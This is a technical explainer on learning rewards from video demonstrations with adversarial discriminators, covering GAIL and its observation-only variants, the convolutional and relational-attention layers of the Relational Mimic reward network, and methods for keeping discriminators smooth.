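# Learning rewards from video demonstrations with convolutional discriminators

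## Learning a reward from an expert's videos

Learning a reward from video is a way to train an agent, such as a robot or a simulated walking figure, when nobody has written a formula that scores its behaviour. A neural network called the discriminator learns to tell video frames of an expert doing the task from frames of the agent, and its output serves as the score. The expert may be a person, but in research it is often another program that has already learned the task in another way. The method belongs to imitation learning, the branch of machine learning that works from demonstrations, and takes most of its techniques from reinforcement learning.

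### Reinforcement learning and its reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in short time steps. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which for a simulated walker consists of the positions, angles and velocities of its body parts. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, such as a set of joint torques, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ according to its dynamics. The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, is the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$.

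After each action the agent receives a number, the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that training aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

the average discounted return of the policy. The policy is usually a neural network, and training makes the actions that led to high returns more probable. Two algorithms for this recur in the literature on imitation: trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Both restrain how far the policy moves in a single update.

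All of this presupposes a reward, and outside video games few tasks come with one. Some goals are hard to specify at all. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give "socially acceptable" behaviour as an example. Goals that seem simple can also be hard to specify. For example, a reward for forward speed alone also rewards a walker for throwing itself forward and falling. Fu and colleagues add that training is sensitive to how often rewards arrive and how large they are, so an agent can learn badly even from a reward that describes the goal correctly.

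### Copying the expert's actions

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which learns a policy without learning a reward. It uses supervised learning to train the policy to predict the action $a$ the expert took in each state $s$, for instance by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(a|s)$ over the recorded pairs. The agent doesn't need to interact with the environment during training.

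When the agent acts on its own, a small error takes it to a state the expert rarely or never visited, as Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. The training data contain few or no examples of such states, so the next error tends to be larger, and the agent drifts further from the expert's path. Researchers call this compounding error.

When actions are discrete, like moves in chess, the imitator's error grows at most polynomially with the length of the task. For continuous actions such as torques, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system damps out disturbances by itself. Their result covers every algorithm that learns only from the recorded demonstrations and returns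 a smooth policy with, at most, simple added noise.

One remedy for compounding error is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It lets the agent act and then asks the expert for the right action in each state the agent reached, which works as long as the expert stays available. Robotics has largely adopted a different remedy, action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of future actions from one observation and executes several of them before using a new observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues write in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) that nearly every recent large-scale robot policy works this way. Their experiments confirm that chunking reduces compounding error, although in many settings a policy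 that acts on a slightly old observation gains as much. Behavioural cloning is therefore still very useful, and compounding error alone is a weaker argument for learned rewards than it was ten years ago.

The stronger argument is that cloning needs a record of the expert's actions, and a video has none. Footage of a person folding a shirt shows where the hands go but not the muscle commands that move them, and a robot with motors could not use those commands anyway. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of imitation without actions, points out that dropping the actions also allows the expert and the agent to have different dynamics, so a slow robot can learn from a fast one.

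One approach is to infer the actions missing from the videos. The agent first experiments in its environment to learn an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts the action taken between two successive states. It then uses this model to label the expert's states with actions and trains a policy on them by behavioral cloning. Cloning brings back compounding error, and the inverse model, which is hard to learn from images, adds its own errors.

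### The adversarial loop

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older alternative to cloning, searches for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains an agent on that reward. Many versions were very slow because they had to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem every time they revised the reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaced this nested search with short alternating updates to two networks, a policy and a discriminator. Its method, GAIL, is the standard form of adversarial imitation.

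In GAIL the discriminator takes a state and an action and outputs a number $D(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon used the opposite labels, with 1 for the agent. Santana notes that most modern code has 1 for the expert, and the formulas below follow the modern usage.) Training repeats a fixed cycle:

1. The agent runs its current policy for one or more episodes and stores the states it visited and the actions it took.
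2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of expert data, with label 1, and fresh agent data, with label 0. Its loss is $-\log D$ on an expert example and $-\log(1-D)$ on an agent example.
3. The discriminator scores each of the agent's steps, and a formula converts the score into a reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as TRPO or PPO changes the policy to increase the return under that reward.
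5. The agent goes back to the environment with the new policy, and the cycle starts again.

The set of expert demonstrations stays the same throughout. Ideally the process settles when the discriminator can no longer do better than chance. A single objective describes both networks:

$$\min_\pi \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

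Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the agent's policy, a measure of how random its actions are, and the weight $\lambda$ controls how much the objective favours randomness; Ho and Ermon set it to zero on all but one of their tasks. The discriminator's updates push the expression up, which amounts to classifying better. The policy's updates push it down. Since the agent has no influence over the expert's data, it can do this, entropy aside, only by making $\log(1-D)$ smaller on its own steps. That is the same as maximising the return under the reward

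$$r(s,a) = -\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big),$$

which is close to zero when the discriminator confidently assigns a step to the agent and grows without limit as $D$ approaches 1.

Santana illustrates one iteration with made-up scores. The agent's behaviour first scores 0.3, which the formula turns into a reward of about 0.36. After a policy update, the new behaviour scores 0.7 and earns about 1.20. The discriminator then trains on the new behaviour, which lowers the score to 0.5 and the reward to about 0.69, although neither the behaviour nor the task has changed. The learned reward depends on what the agent has recently been doing, and Ho and Ermon accordingly interpret the discriminator as a "local cost function" that guides the current policy towards the expert.

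They tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using exact states and recorded actions instead of images. On the hardest, a three-dimensional humanoid, behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried. On Reacher, an arm-reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL probably does better on the harder tasks because the agent receives rewards in the states it actually reaches, including those off the expert's path, and so can learn to recover. However, GAIL needed roughly as much interaction with the environment as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the task's own score.

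Adversarial imitation keeps training the reward network against the agent, on data that always include the agent's latest behaviour, whereas some other kinds of reward learning fit a separate reward model once and then leave it fixed. In GAIL, the reward network is the discriminator. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, it is a term inside the discriminator, combined with the policy's action probabilities. Fu and colleagues wanted a reward they could keep and reuse, and they objected that GAIL's discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything once imitation has fully succeeded.

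### From states and actions to stacks of frames

GAIL's discriminator still needs the expert's actions as input. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) removed that requirement by giving the discriminator a pair of successive states, $(s, s')$, instead of a state and an action. Their method is called GAIfO, and the general problem is called imitation from observation. They argued that the agent should have the same effect on the environment as the expert but need not take the same actions.

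Replacing the expert's action with the next state loses little information if the dynamics are nearly deterministic. Each action then leads from a given state to one predictable next state, so the two states together reveal which action the expert took, as long as different actions lead to different states. If the dynamics are highly random, the same action can lead to many next states, and the pair is weaker evidence of the expert's choice. Blondé, Tang and colleagues (2019) note in *Relational Mimic for Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning* that all the benchmark environments of the time were close to deterministic, so the published successes come from favourable conditions.

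Another problem with images is that a single one does not show velocity. A photograph of a pendulum near the top of its swing looks the same whether the pendulum is rising, falling or at rest, and each case calls for a different action. Most video methods therefore give their networks several consecutive frames stacked together, from which the networks can infer motion. In the visual version of GAIfO, the policy receives four greyscale frames and the discriminator receives three, the last of which shows the result of the agent's action. *Imitation Learning from Video by Leveraging Proprioception* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) presents a later method in which only the discriminator receives images, in stacks of four, and the policy receives the agent's joint angles directly. The reward therefore still depends on how the agent looks from outside.

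Blondé and colleagues use stacks for both networks. If $s^k_{t+1}$ denotes the $k$ most recent frames after the agent's action, their reward is

$$r(s^k_{t+1}) = -\log\big(1 - D(s^k_{t+1})\big).$$

The last two frames of the stack show the scene before and after the action, so they can substitute for the action, while the whole stack shows the motion. This only works if the expert's video and the agent's view have the same frame rate. Otherwise the same gait would look faster in one than in the other, and the agent would learn the wrong speed.

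In Torabi and colleagues' experiments, the GAIfO agents had only images and did not reach the level of the experts, which had learned from exact body states. But the GAIfO agents did about as well as an agent that also had only images and trained on the task's own score. On these tasks, the shortfall therefore seems to come mostly from the images and not from the substitute reward. Learning this way also takes a great deal of practice, which *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Video using a State Observer* (Karnan, Torabi and colleagues, 2022) attributes in part to the large number of values in a video frame.

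### Telling images apart and judging the task

The discriminator's training data are labeled only by source, "expert" or "agent", and not by how well the walker is walking. The discriminator can therefore lower its loss using anything that separates the two sources, such as the walker's gait, the shade of the floor, or the camera angle. If every expert video were slightly brighter than the agent's, brightness alone would give an almost perfect classifier, but the resulting reward would carry no information about walking. A difference like this, visible in the images but irrelevant to the task, is a spurious feature.

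The setup of standard experiments excludes such differences. Blondé and colleagues, for example, rendered the expert and the agent with the same software and camera view, so behaviour is the main thing that can differ. By contrast, a video of a person in a kitchen differs in almost every way from the camera feed of a robot in a laboratory.

The learned reward may reflect the task the demonstrator had in mind, or merely whatever distinguishes the two groups of images. Researchers can test this in simulated benchmarks, because each comes with a true reward, the score that defines success. They typically train the expert on the true reward, hide it from the agent, and use it again only to evaluate the result.

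A learned reward can track the true one in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, the reward changes with every discriminator update but still leads the agent to a high true return over the course of training. In the strong sense, a single frozen copy of the reward gives higher totals to behaviour that accomplishes more of the task, including behaviour absent from both the expert's videos and the agent's history, and a new agent trained on that copy alone learns to do the task well. The weak sense can hold without the strong one, since a discriminator that only penalises the agent's latest departure from the expert may guide training well but be useless as a description of the goal.

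Several kinds of evidence bear on the matter, and they do not all test the same thing:

- Mathematical analysis shows what an ideally trained discriminator computes, and under what assumptions a reward inside it matches the true one.
- The agent's final true return, the figure papers usually report, tests tracking in the weak sense only.
- Direct measurements set the learned reward beside the true reward on the same behaviour.
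- Some experiments add an irrelevant visual difference between the expert's images and the agent's and check whether the reward follows it.
- Tests with a frozen reward, or with an environment that has changed since training, come closest to the strong sense.
- Work on physical robots, and on agents that optimise a visual reward very hard, shows whether the reward holds up away from the matched images of a simulator.

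## The convolutional layers of a reward network

A discriminator's layers make some differences between the expert's frames and the agent's easier to detect than others. Reward networks for images usually begin with convolutions, which detect small local patterns and combine them into larger ones. The reward network of Relational Mimic is a useful example because Blondé and colleagues, who developed the method, described every layer and omitted only the number of filters. Its input is a stack of $k$ greyscale frames, each 84 × 84 pixels, and they ran it with $k=4$ and $k=8$.

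### What a convolution computes

A convolutional layer slides small grids of trained weights, called filters, over the image, as the tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) explains. At each stop it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. Take a filter of 4×4 weights that moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2) over an image with a border of zeros one pixel wide (a padding of 1). Its output at row $i$ and column $j$, counting from zero, is

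$$y(i,j) = b + \sum_{m=1}^{k}\sum_{u=0}^{3}\sum_{v=0}^{3} w_m(u,v)\,x_m(2i+u-1,\;2j+v-1),$$

where $x_m$ is the $m$-th frame of the stack, $w_m$ holds the filter's weights for that frame and $b$ is a trained constant. The grid of outputs is a feature map. A layer has many filters, each with its own map, and the next layer treats those maps the way the first one treated the frames.

The sum over $m$ means that a filter covers the same spot in all the frames at once. Suppose its weights are positive on the newest frame and equal in size but negative on the frame before. Its output is then $b$ wherever nothing has moved, and differs from $b$ where a leg has just passed. The first layer can therefore detect motion, though only within a patch four pixels wide.

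A 4×4 filter applied to four frames has 4×4×4 = 64 weights and one constant, whereas a unit in a dense layer, which connects to every input, would need 28,224 weights. The convolution also reuses its weights at every position, so a pattern learned from a foot on the left of the frame works for a foot on the right. This helps when there are few expert videos, such as the eight used for Relational Mimic.

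Older image classifiers used a stride of 1 and shrank the maps with separate pooling layers. Max pooling, for example, applies a fixed rule that keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block and discards its position within the block. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) replaced pooling with convolutions of stride 2 so that the network could learn its own way of shrinking the image. Their design, DCGAN, was for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones. Because the exact position of a limb matters a great deal for a walking figure, Blondé and colleagues gave their policy network only one layer that pools over space. Their reward network has no such layers.

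A discriminator with pooling can still work. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Policy Gradient from Demonstration and Curiosity*, used 2×2 max pooling and plain ReLU activations, and their agents learned faster with the discriminator's reward than without it. But those agents moved around small grid worlds and also received a reward from the environment, so the result is only weak evidence that pooling works for video.

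### The layers of Relational Mimic

All five convolutions in the network have 4×4 filters, a stride of 2, a padding of 1 and leaky ReLU activations with a slope of 0.1. Each one reduces a map $n$ units wide to $\lfloor (n+2-4)/2 \rfloor + 1$ units, so the width goes from 84 to 42, 21, 10, 5 and 2.

The receptive field, the patch of the original frame that a unit's value depends on, grows as the maps shrink. After the first convolution it is 4 pixels wide, and neighbouring units are 2 pixels apart in the frame. The second filter spans four of those units, which adds three gaps of 2 pixels and makes the field 4 + 6 = 10 pixels wide. The spacing doubles with every layer, so the later convolutions add 12, 24 and 48 pixels.

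| Layer | Output map | Receptive field, ignoring the relational blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Input, with pixel values divided by 255 | 84 × 84 | 1 pixel |
| Convolution 1 | 42 × 42 | 4 × 4 |
| Convolution 2 | 21 × 21 | 10 × 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 10 × 10 | 22 × 22 |
| Relational block | 10 × 10 | – |
| Convolution 4 | 5 × 5 | 46 × 46 |
| Relational block | 5 × 5 | – |
| Convolution 5 | 2 × 2 | 94 × 94 |
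| Dense layer | 256 units | whole frame |

A receptive field of 94 pixels is wider than the frame, but part of it extends past the frame's edge. In the last map, the left of the two columns of units depends on the first 63 columns of pixels and the right one on all but the first, so only the dense layer uses the whole frame.

After three convolutions, each unit depends on a patch about a quarter as wide as the frame. If the walker's feet are further apart than that, no unit at this depth can detect whether they move in step. The fourth convolution widens the patch to just over half the frame, but it leaves a map of only 25 positions. The two relational blocks, a form of self-attention explained in the next section, let distant positions influence each other earlier, while the map still has 10×10 positions.

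The published table ends at the dense layer, but a discriminator must output a single number, so one more output unit must follow. Its raw value $f$, the logit, becomes a probability through $D = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ therefore equals $\log(1+e^{f})$. A logit of −5 gives a reward of 0.007, a logit of 0 gives 0.69, and a logit of 5 gives 5.007. When the logit is well above zero, the reward is nearly equal to it, so any jump in the logit becomes a jump in the reward.

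### Leaky activations

Five convolutions with no nonlinear function between them would be equivalent to a single linear operation. The usual nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A leaky ReLU instead multiplies negative values by a small constant.

The difference shows up in training. Suppose a unit computes $z = wx$ with $w=-2$ and $x=1$, so $z=-2$, and its output after the activation is the network's logit. The input comes from an expert frame, so the loss is $-\log D$, whose derivative with respect to the logit is $D-1$. Backpropagation computes the gradient for $w$ by multiplying this derivative by the slope of the activation at $z$ and by $x$.

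- With a plain ReLU the output is 0 and $D$ is 0.5. The derivative for $w$ is −0.5 × 0 × 1 = 0, so $w$ stays where it is, although the network has given an expert frame no better than even odds.
- With a slope of 0.1 the output is −0.2 and $D$ is about 0.45. The derivative is −0.55 × 0.1 × 1 = −0.055. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises $w$ and with it the logit, which is right for an expert frame.

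A ReLU unit whose $z$ is negative for every training image receives no gradient from any of them. Such a unit is called dead, and it recovers only if changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. A leaky ReLU passes some gradient when $z$ is negative, but the gradient can still become very small. With a slope of 0.1, a path through five negative units shrinks it by a factor of 100,000.

The use of leaky activations in discriminators comes from DCGAN. Radford and colleagues reported that these activations worked well, especially at higher resolutions, and used a slope of 0.2 in all their models. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019), discriminators use them because the generator gets its gradients from the discriminator, so dead units there would harm both networks.

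Only half of this reasoning applies to imitation. An image generator learns by following the discriminator's gradient back through the pixels. An agent receives no such gradient, because a simulator produces the images from its actions and an algorithm like PPO uses only the value of the reward. Dead units in a reward network therefore slow down the discriminator's own learning, but they don't block any gradient to the agent.

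No published study appears to isolate the effect of the leaky ReLU's slope in a convolutional reward network. The closest is *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), which trained more than 500,000 agents with randomly varied settings. It compared six activations in the discriminator, including ReLU and leaky ReLU, and found that all performed about equally well, with the sigmoid best on human demonstrations. However, its discriminators were small dense networks that received body states instead of images, and it did not vary the slope. A slope of 0.1 is best regarded as a convention with no known harm.

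### Two other designs

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) adapted AIRL to images and called the result CNN-AIRL. Their reward network has three convolutions and two dense layers. They based it on the network that Mnih and colleagues (2015) trained to play Atari games. That network has filters of 8×8, 4×4 and 3×3 with strides of 4, 2 and 1. These layers reduce a frame 84 pixels wide to 20, 9 and then 7 units, and each unit in the last map depends on a patch 36 pixels wide. CNN-AIRL therefore relies much more on its dense layers to combine distant parts of the screen than Relational Mimic does.

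The network uses leaky activations and batch normalisation, both taken from DCGAN. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values to mean zero and standard deviation one across the batch of training images. Some versions of the network also receive the agent's action. An action such as "move left" has no location in the image, so it is encoded as a row of zeros with a single one and appended to the output of the convolutions, before the dense layers. Adding the action made little difference on Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks.

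The other design comes from *MORAL*, in which Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) learned separate rewards from several experts and then combined them. Their inputs were small grid worlds with one binary channel for each type of object. They used a dense discriminator on a 6×6 grid but found dense networks insufficient for larger grids, so they switched to convolutions for a 16×16 one. This is modest direct evidence that convolutions help a reward network, even on inputs far simpler than video.

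The convolutional version has two parallel streams, $g$ and $h$, each with three convolutions and a linear layer. They combine into

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

a form that Fu and colleagues introduced for AIRL in the hope of separating the goal, in $g$, from temporary guidance, in $h$. Peschl and colleagues adopted it only to match the earlier implementation and used the whole of $f$ as the reward. Their filters have a stride of 1 and no padding, since a 16×16 grid needs little shrinking, and their leaky activations have a slope of 0.01. The slopes in DCGAN, Relational Mimic and *MORAL* therefore differ by a factor of up to 20, and all three networks trained successfully.

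### Keeping the discriminator from becoming too sharp

A network of this size can soon separate eight expert videos from the agent's frames almost perfectly, which makes the reward much less useful. If the agent's steps all have logits around −10, their rewards are all around 0.00005, and a slightly better step gets almost no extra reward. The reward may also change abruptly between the two groups of images, so that a tiny change in the picture takes the logit from −6 to 6 and the reward from nearly zero to 6.

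Several remedies limit how fast the logit can change. A function is $K$-Lipschitz if

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le K\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs, where $\lVert x-y\rVert$ is the Euclidean distance between their pixel values.

**Gradient penalty.** Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, added a term to the discriminator's loss that punishes steep slopes. For imitation it reads

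$$\nu\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\Big[\big(\lVert\nabla_{\hat x} f(\hat x)\rVert_2-1\big)^2\Big],\qquad \hat x=\epsilon x_E+(1-\epsilon)x_\pi,$$

where $x_E$ is an expert stack, $x_\pi$ an agent stack and $\epsilon$ a random number between 0 and 1. The blend $\hat x$ looks like a double exposure of the two. By pushing the slope towards 1 at such points, the penalty prevents a cliff from forming between the expert's images and the agent's. The weight $\nu$ was 10 in the original work on image generation, while Orsini and colleagues found 1 best overall for imitation.

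Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random network designs with different activations, depths and normalisation, and trained each with their method and with the standard GAN objective. They set the threshold for success at an Inception score (an automatic measure of image quality) of 5. Of the 200 designs, 147 succeeded only with their method, 42 with both and none only with the standard one. Their method also used a different loss, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the penalty alone. Still, the details of the architecture probably matter less with a constraint of this kind.

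The penalty does not work with batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch, so the slope for a single image is no longer meaningful. Gulrajani and colleagues recommend layer normalisation instead, which rescales values within one example. Relational Mimic uses layer normalisation in its dense layers.

**Spectral normalisation.** Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, constrain the weights directly. They divide each layer's weight matrix $W$ by its spectral norm, the most by which it can stretch any input:

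$$\bar W = \frac{W}{\sigma(W)},\qquad \sigma(W)=\max_{h\neq 0}\frac{\lVert Wh\rVert_2}{\lVert h\rVert_2}.$$

A chain of layers can magnify the difference between two inputs by at most the product of the layers' norms, and neither ReLU nor leaky ReLU adds to this. Seven layers with a norm of 3 could magnify a difference up to 2,187 times. After normalisation each layer has a norm of 1, so the product is also 1 and small differences cannot grow from layer to layer. This applies to all inputs, whereas the gradient penalty acts only on the blends in the current batch. Miyato and colleagues add that those blends shift as the generator changes, and that the penalty requires an extra pass through the network.

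The guarantee is looser for convolutions. Miyato and colleagues flatten the filters into a matrix and normalise it, which does not account for the overlap between neighbouring windows. With 4×4 filters and a stride of 2, each pixel falls into as many as four windows, so a layer can still double the distance between two inputs, and five layers can multiply it by up to 32. This calculation does not cover the relational blocks, which multiply features by one another. Blondé and colleagues used spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty together.

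Both constraints make the discriminator smoother and so easier to learn from, but neither is enough to make its reward follow the task. If the discriminator is exactly 1-Lipschitz and every expert frame is brighter than the agent's by 1% of the full range, the inputs are 1.68 apart over their 28,224 values, which allows logits of 0.84 and −0.84 and thus rewards of 1.20 and 0.36. Moving a single white pixel, such as a bullet in a game, one step sideways on a black background in the newest frame changes the input by a distance of only $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41, so the logit can change less than it can for the faint difference in brightness. Tucker and colleagues point out that rewards in video games often depend on such details, because a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing.

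Researchers disagree about how necessary these constraints are. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, called a Lipschitz constraint indispensable for imitation with off-policy algorithms, which reuse old experience. Orsini and colleagues then got excellent results without any such constraint on four of the same simulated walkers, after tuning the other settings much more widely. Constraints did help on harder tasks, such as the humanoid. Spectral normalisation was best overall, but dropout and weight decay, two ordinary remedies for overfitting, came close. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) also reports that spectral normalisation seemed to make training more stable, but does not test this rigorously. A discriminator probably needs some restraint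 on difficult tasks, and the exact kind matters less. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, restraint was more necessary with human demonstrations, probably because a discriminator easily learns to rely on one person's quirks.

Another option is data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, for instance by shifting them or changing their brightness, so that the discriminator can't rely on those properties. Expert and agent images must undergo the same kinds of change, or the discriminator could use the changes to tell them apart. All frames in a stack must also shift together, since separate shifts would look like motion. A related technique, mixup, trains the discriminator on blends of expert and agent inputs, with labels blended in the same proportion. This discourages extreme outputs for inputs that fall between the two groups.

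The original AIRL code compared the expert with only the agent's latest run. Tucker and colleagues found that one run of 1,024 steps was too little data, so they also included the several runs before it. To check for overfitting, they tested the discriminator on new episodes from the same expert. If it assigns more than half of these to the agent, it has memorised its training videos. Using more data drastically reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

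Orsini and colleagues likewise got the best results with the largest store of past agent data they tried. But with older samples, the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of everything the agent has done, not just its present behaviour. Relational Mimic, by contrast, empties its store after every cycle.

A discriminator can also learn more slowly. Peschl and colleagues set its learning rate to a tenth of the policy's on their larger grid to avoid overfitting. Orsini and colleagues found that a discriminator without a constraint inside the network did best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

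**Reward normalisation.** The last measure protects the agent from changes in the discriminator without altering the discriminator itself. Policy algorithms estimate how much reward will follow from each state, and these estimates go out of date whenever the discriminator is updated. Tucker and colleagues therefore take the rewards in the most recent training sample, subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 before an update become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as do rewards of 2, 4 and 6 after it.

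They justify this by saying that adding a constant to the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive constant, does not change the best policy. That is true when all episodes have the same length. If a walker's episode ends when it falls, a reward that is always positive encourages it to stay upright, and subtracting the mean removes some of that incentive. The incentive can be strong. On tasks with variable episode lengths, Orsini and colleagues found that the always-positive reward $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the alternatives, but the advantage disappeared once they corrected for the difference in length.

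## Relational blocks in a reward network

Walking and hopping differ in how the two feet move relative to each other, but a small stack of convolutions can compare distant parts of a frame only in its last layers. By then, the feature map in Relational Mimic's reward network has shrunk to 5×5 positions or fewer, so the earlier layers must preserve the details of both feet until that point.

The final dense layer can compare any two positions, but inefficiently. It has separate weights for each position, so it must relearn the same comparison for every pair of positions where the feet might be. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues make this argument about dense networks in general in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (2017).

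Zhang, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) observed in *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks* that convolutional GANs often drew dogs with realistic fur but without clearly separate feet. They suggest that a small network may be unable to represent long-range patterns, or that training may fail to coordinate the several layers required to represent them. The discriminators probably had the same weakness, because a discriminator that reliably detected this flaw would have pushed the generator to correct it.

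### What the block computes

A relational block sits between two convolutions and lets every position of a feature map use information from every other position in a single step. Blondé and colleagues adapted it from a design in *Non-local Neural Networks* (Wang, Girshick and colleagues, 2017). Its core operation is self-attention, which transformer language models also use.

Suppose the map has $N$ positions, and let $u_i$ be the list of channel values at position $i$. The block then works as follows:

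1. Three 1×1 convolutions turn each $u_i$ into a query $q(u_i)=W_q u_i$, a key $k(u_i)=W_k u_i$ and a value $v(u_i)=W_v u_i$. A 1×1 convolution multiplies the vector at each position by the same trained matrix and ignores the neighbours. In Relational Mimic, queries and keys have half as many channels as $u_i$.
2. The block takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$, including $i$ itself. A large product means a good match.
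3. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total.
4. The block multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.
5. Another 1×1 convolution, $e(\cdot)$, transforms this sum, and the block adds the original $u_i$ to it.

The full equation is

$$u_i \;\mapsto\; e\!\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\exp\!\big(q(u_i)^{\top}k(u_j)\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}\exp\!\big(q(u_i)^{\top}k(u_l)\big)}\;v(u_j)\right)+u_i .$$

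A convolution applies the same trained weights to every image. In a relational block, only the matrices are fixed after training, and the block computes the weight between two positions from the current image's content at those positions.

The addition in the last step is a residual connection. If $e$ outputs zeros, the block passes its input through unchanged. Blondé and colleagues included the connection so that the network would focus on local features before learning distant ones. Zhang and colleagues make this order explicit by multiplying the attention output by a trainable number that starts at zero, so their block has no effect at first and gains influence only as training moves that number away from zero.

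### An example with three positions

Suppose a map has three positions and two channels. The first channel is 1 where there is a foot and 0 elsewhere. The second is 1 for forward motion, −1 for backward motion and 0 for no motion. The first position shows the left foot swinging forward, the second shows the right foot moving back, and the third shows background.

Let the query and the key each consist of the first channel alone. Let the value keep the second channel and set the first to zero, and let $e$ leave its input unchanged. The left foot's query is 1, which gives:

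| Position | $u_j$ | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left foot | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.42 | (0, 1) |
| Right foot | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.42 | (0, −1) |
| Background | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.16 | (0, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is 0.42 × (0, 1) + 0.42 × (0, −1) + 0.16 × (0, 0) = (0, 0). Adding the original vector gives an output of (1, 1) for the left foot.

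If the right foot swings forward too, its vector becomes (1, 1). The scores and weights stay the same, but the sum becomes (0, 0.84) and the left foot's output becomes (1, 1.84), even though the left foot's own motion hasn't changed. A later layer can use the second channel to distinguish walking (a value near 1) from hopping (near 1.84), wherever the feet are in the frame.

The background position has a query of 0, so all its scores are 0 and each weight is one third. Its output also changes, from (0, 0) to (0, 0.67), so even a patch of empty background now carries information about the feet.

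### The cost of comparing every pair

A map with $N$ positions needs $N^2$ weights, one for each ordered pair of positions. Relational Mimic has its two relational blocks where the maps are already small.

| Block placed after | Map | Positions | Pairwise weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 42 × 42 | 1,764 | 3,111,696 |
| Convolution 2 | 21 × 21 | 441 | 194,481 |
| Convolution 3 (used) | 10 × 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
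| Convolution 4 (used) | 5 × 5 | 25 | 625 |

Doubling the width and height of a map quadruples the positions and multiplies the pairs by 16. Training also requires storing the weights for every example in a batch to compute gradients. For a batch of 64 frame stacks at four bytes per number, a block after the first convolution would need about 800 megabytes for its weights alone, compared with 2.6 megabytes after the third.

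A relational block adds little computation when the feature maps are small. Blondé and colleagues also put one in their policy network, where it raised the computation for one pass by about 1%, from 13.71 to 13.84 million operations.

The block may also help least on small maps. Zhang and colleagues placed attention at different depths of a GAN for 128×128 images and measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between generated and real images (lower is better). The FID was 22.96 without attention, 22.98 with attention on an 8×8 map, 22.14 on a 16×16 map and 18.28 on a 32×32 map. They argue that attention on a very small map acts much like an ordinary convolution.

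Neighbouring positions in those 16×16 and 8×8 maps are 8 and 16 pixels apart in the image, as in the two maps where Relational Mimic has its blocks. By this evidence, its first block should help a little and its second hardly at all. However, Zhang and colleagues changed the generator and the discriminator together, and photographs of dogs look very different from rendered stick figures. Wang and colleagues still found a gain on a 7×7 map, though it was smaller than on larger maps. Blondé and colleagues reported that relational blocks mattered more in the reward network than in the policy or value network, but their ablation did not compare blocks at different depths.

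### Mixing information over time

According to Blondé and colleagues, the block lets the network pass messages between locations that are distant in space, time or both. This is only partly true of time, because the first convolution merges the stacked frames into channels and the resulting map has no time axis. Each position in the 10×10 map stands for a place, and its channels summarise what happened there during the whole stack.

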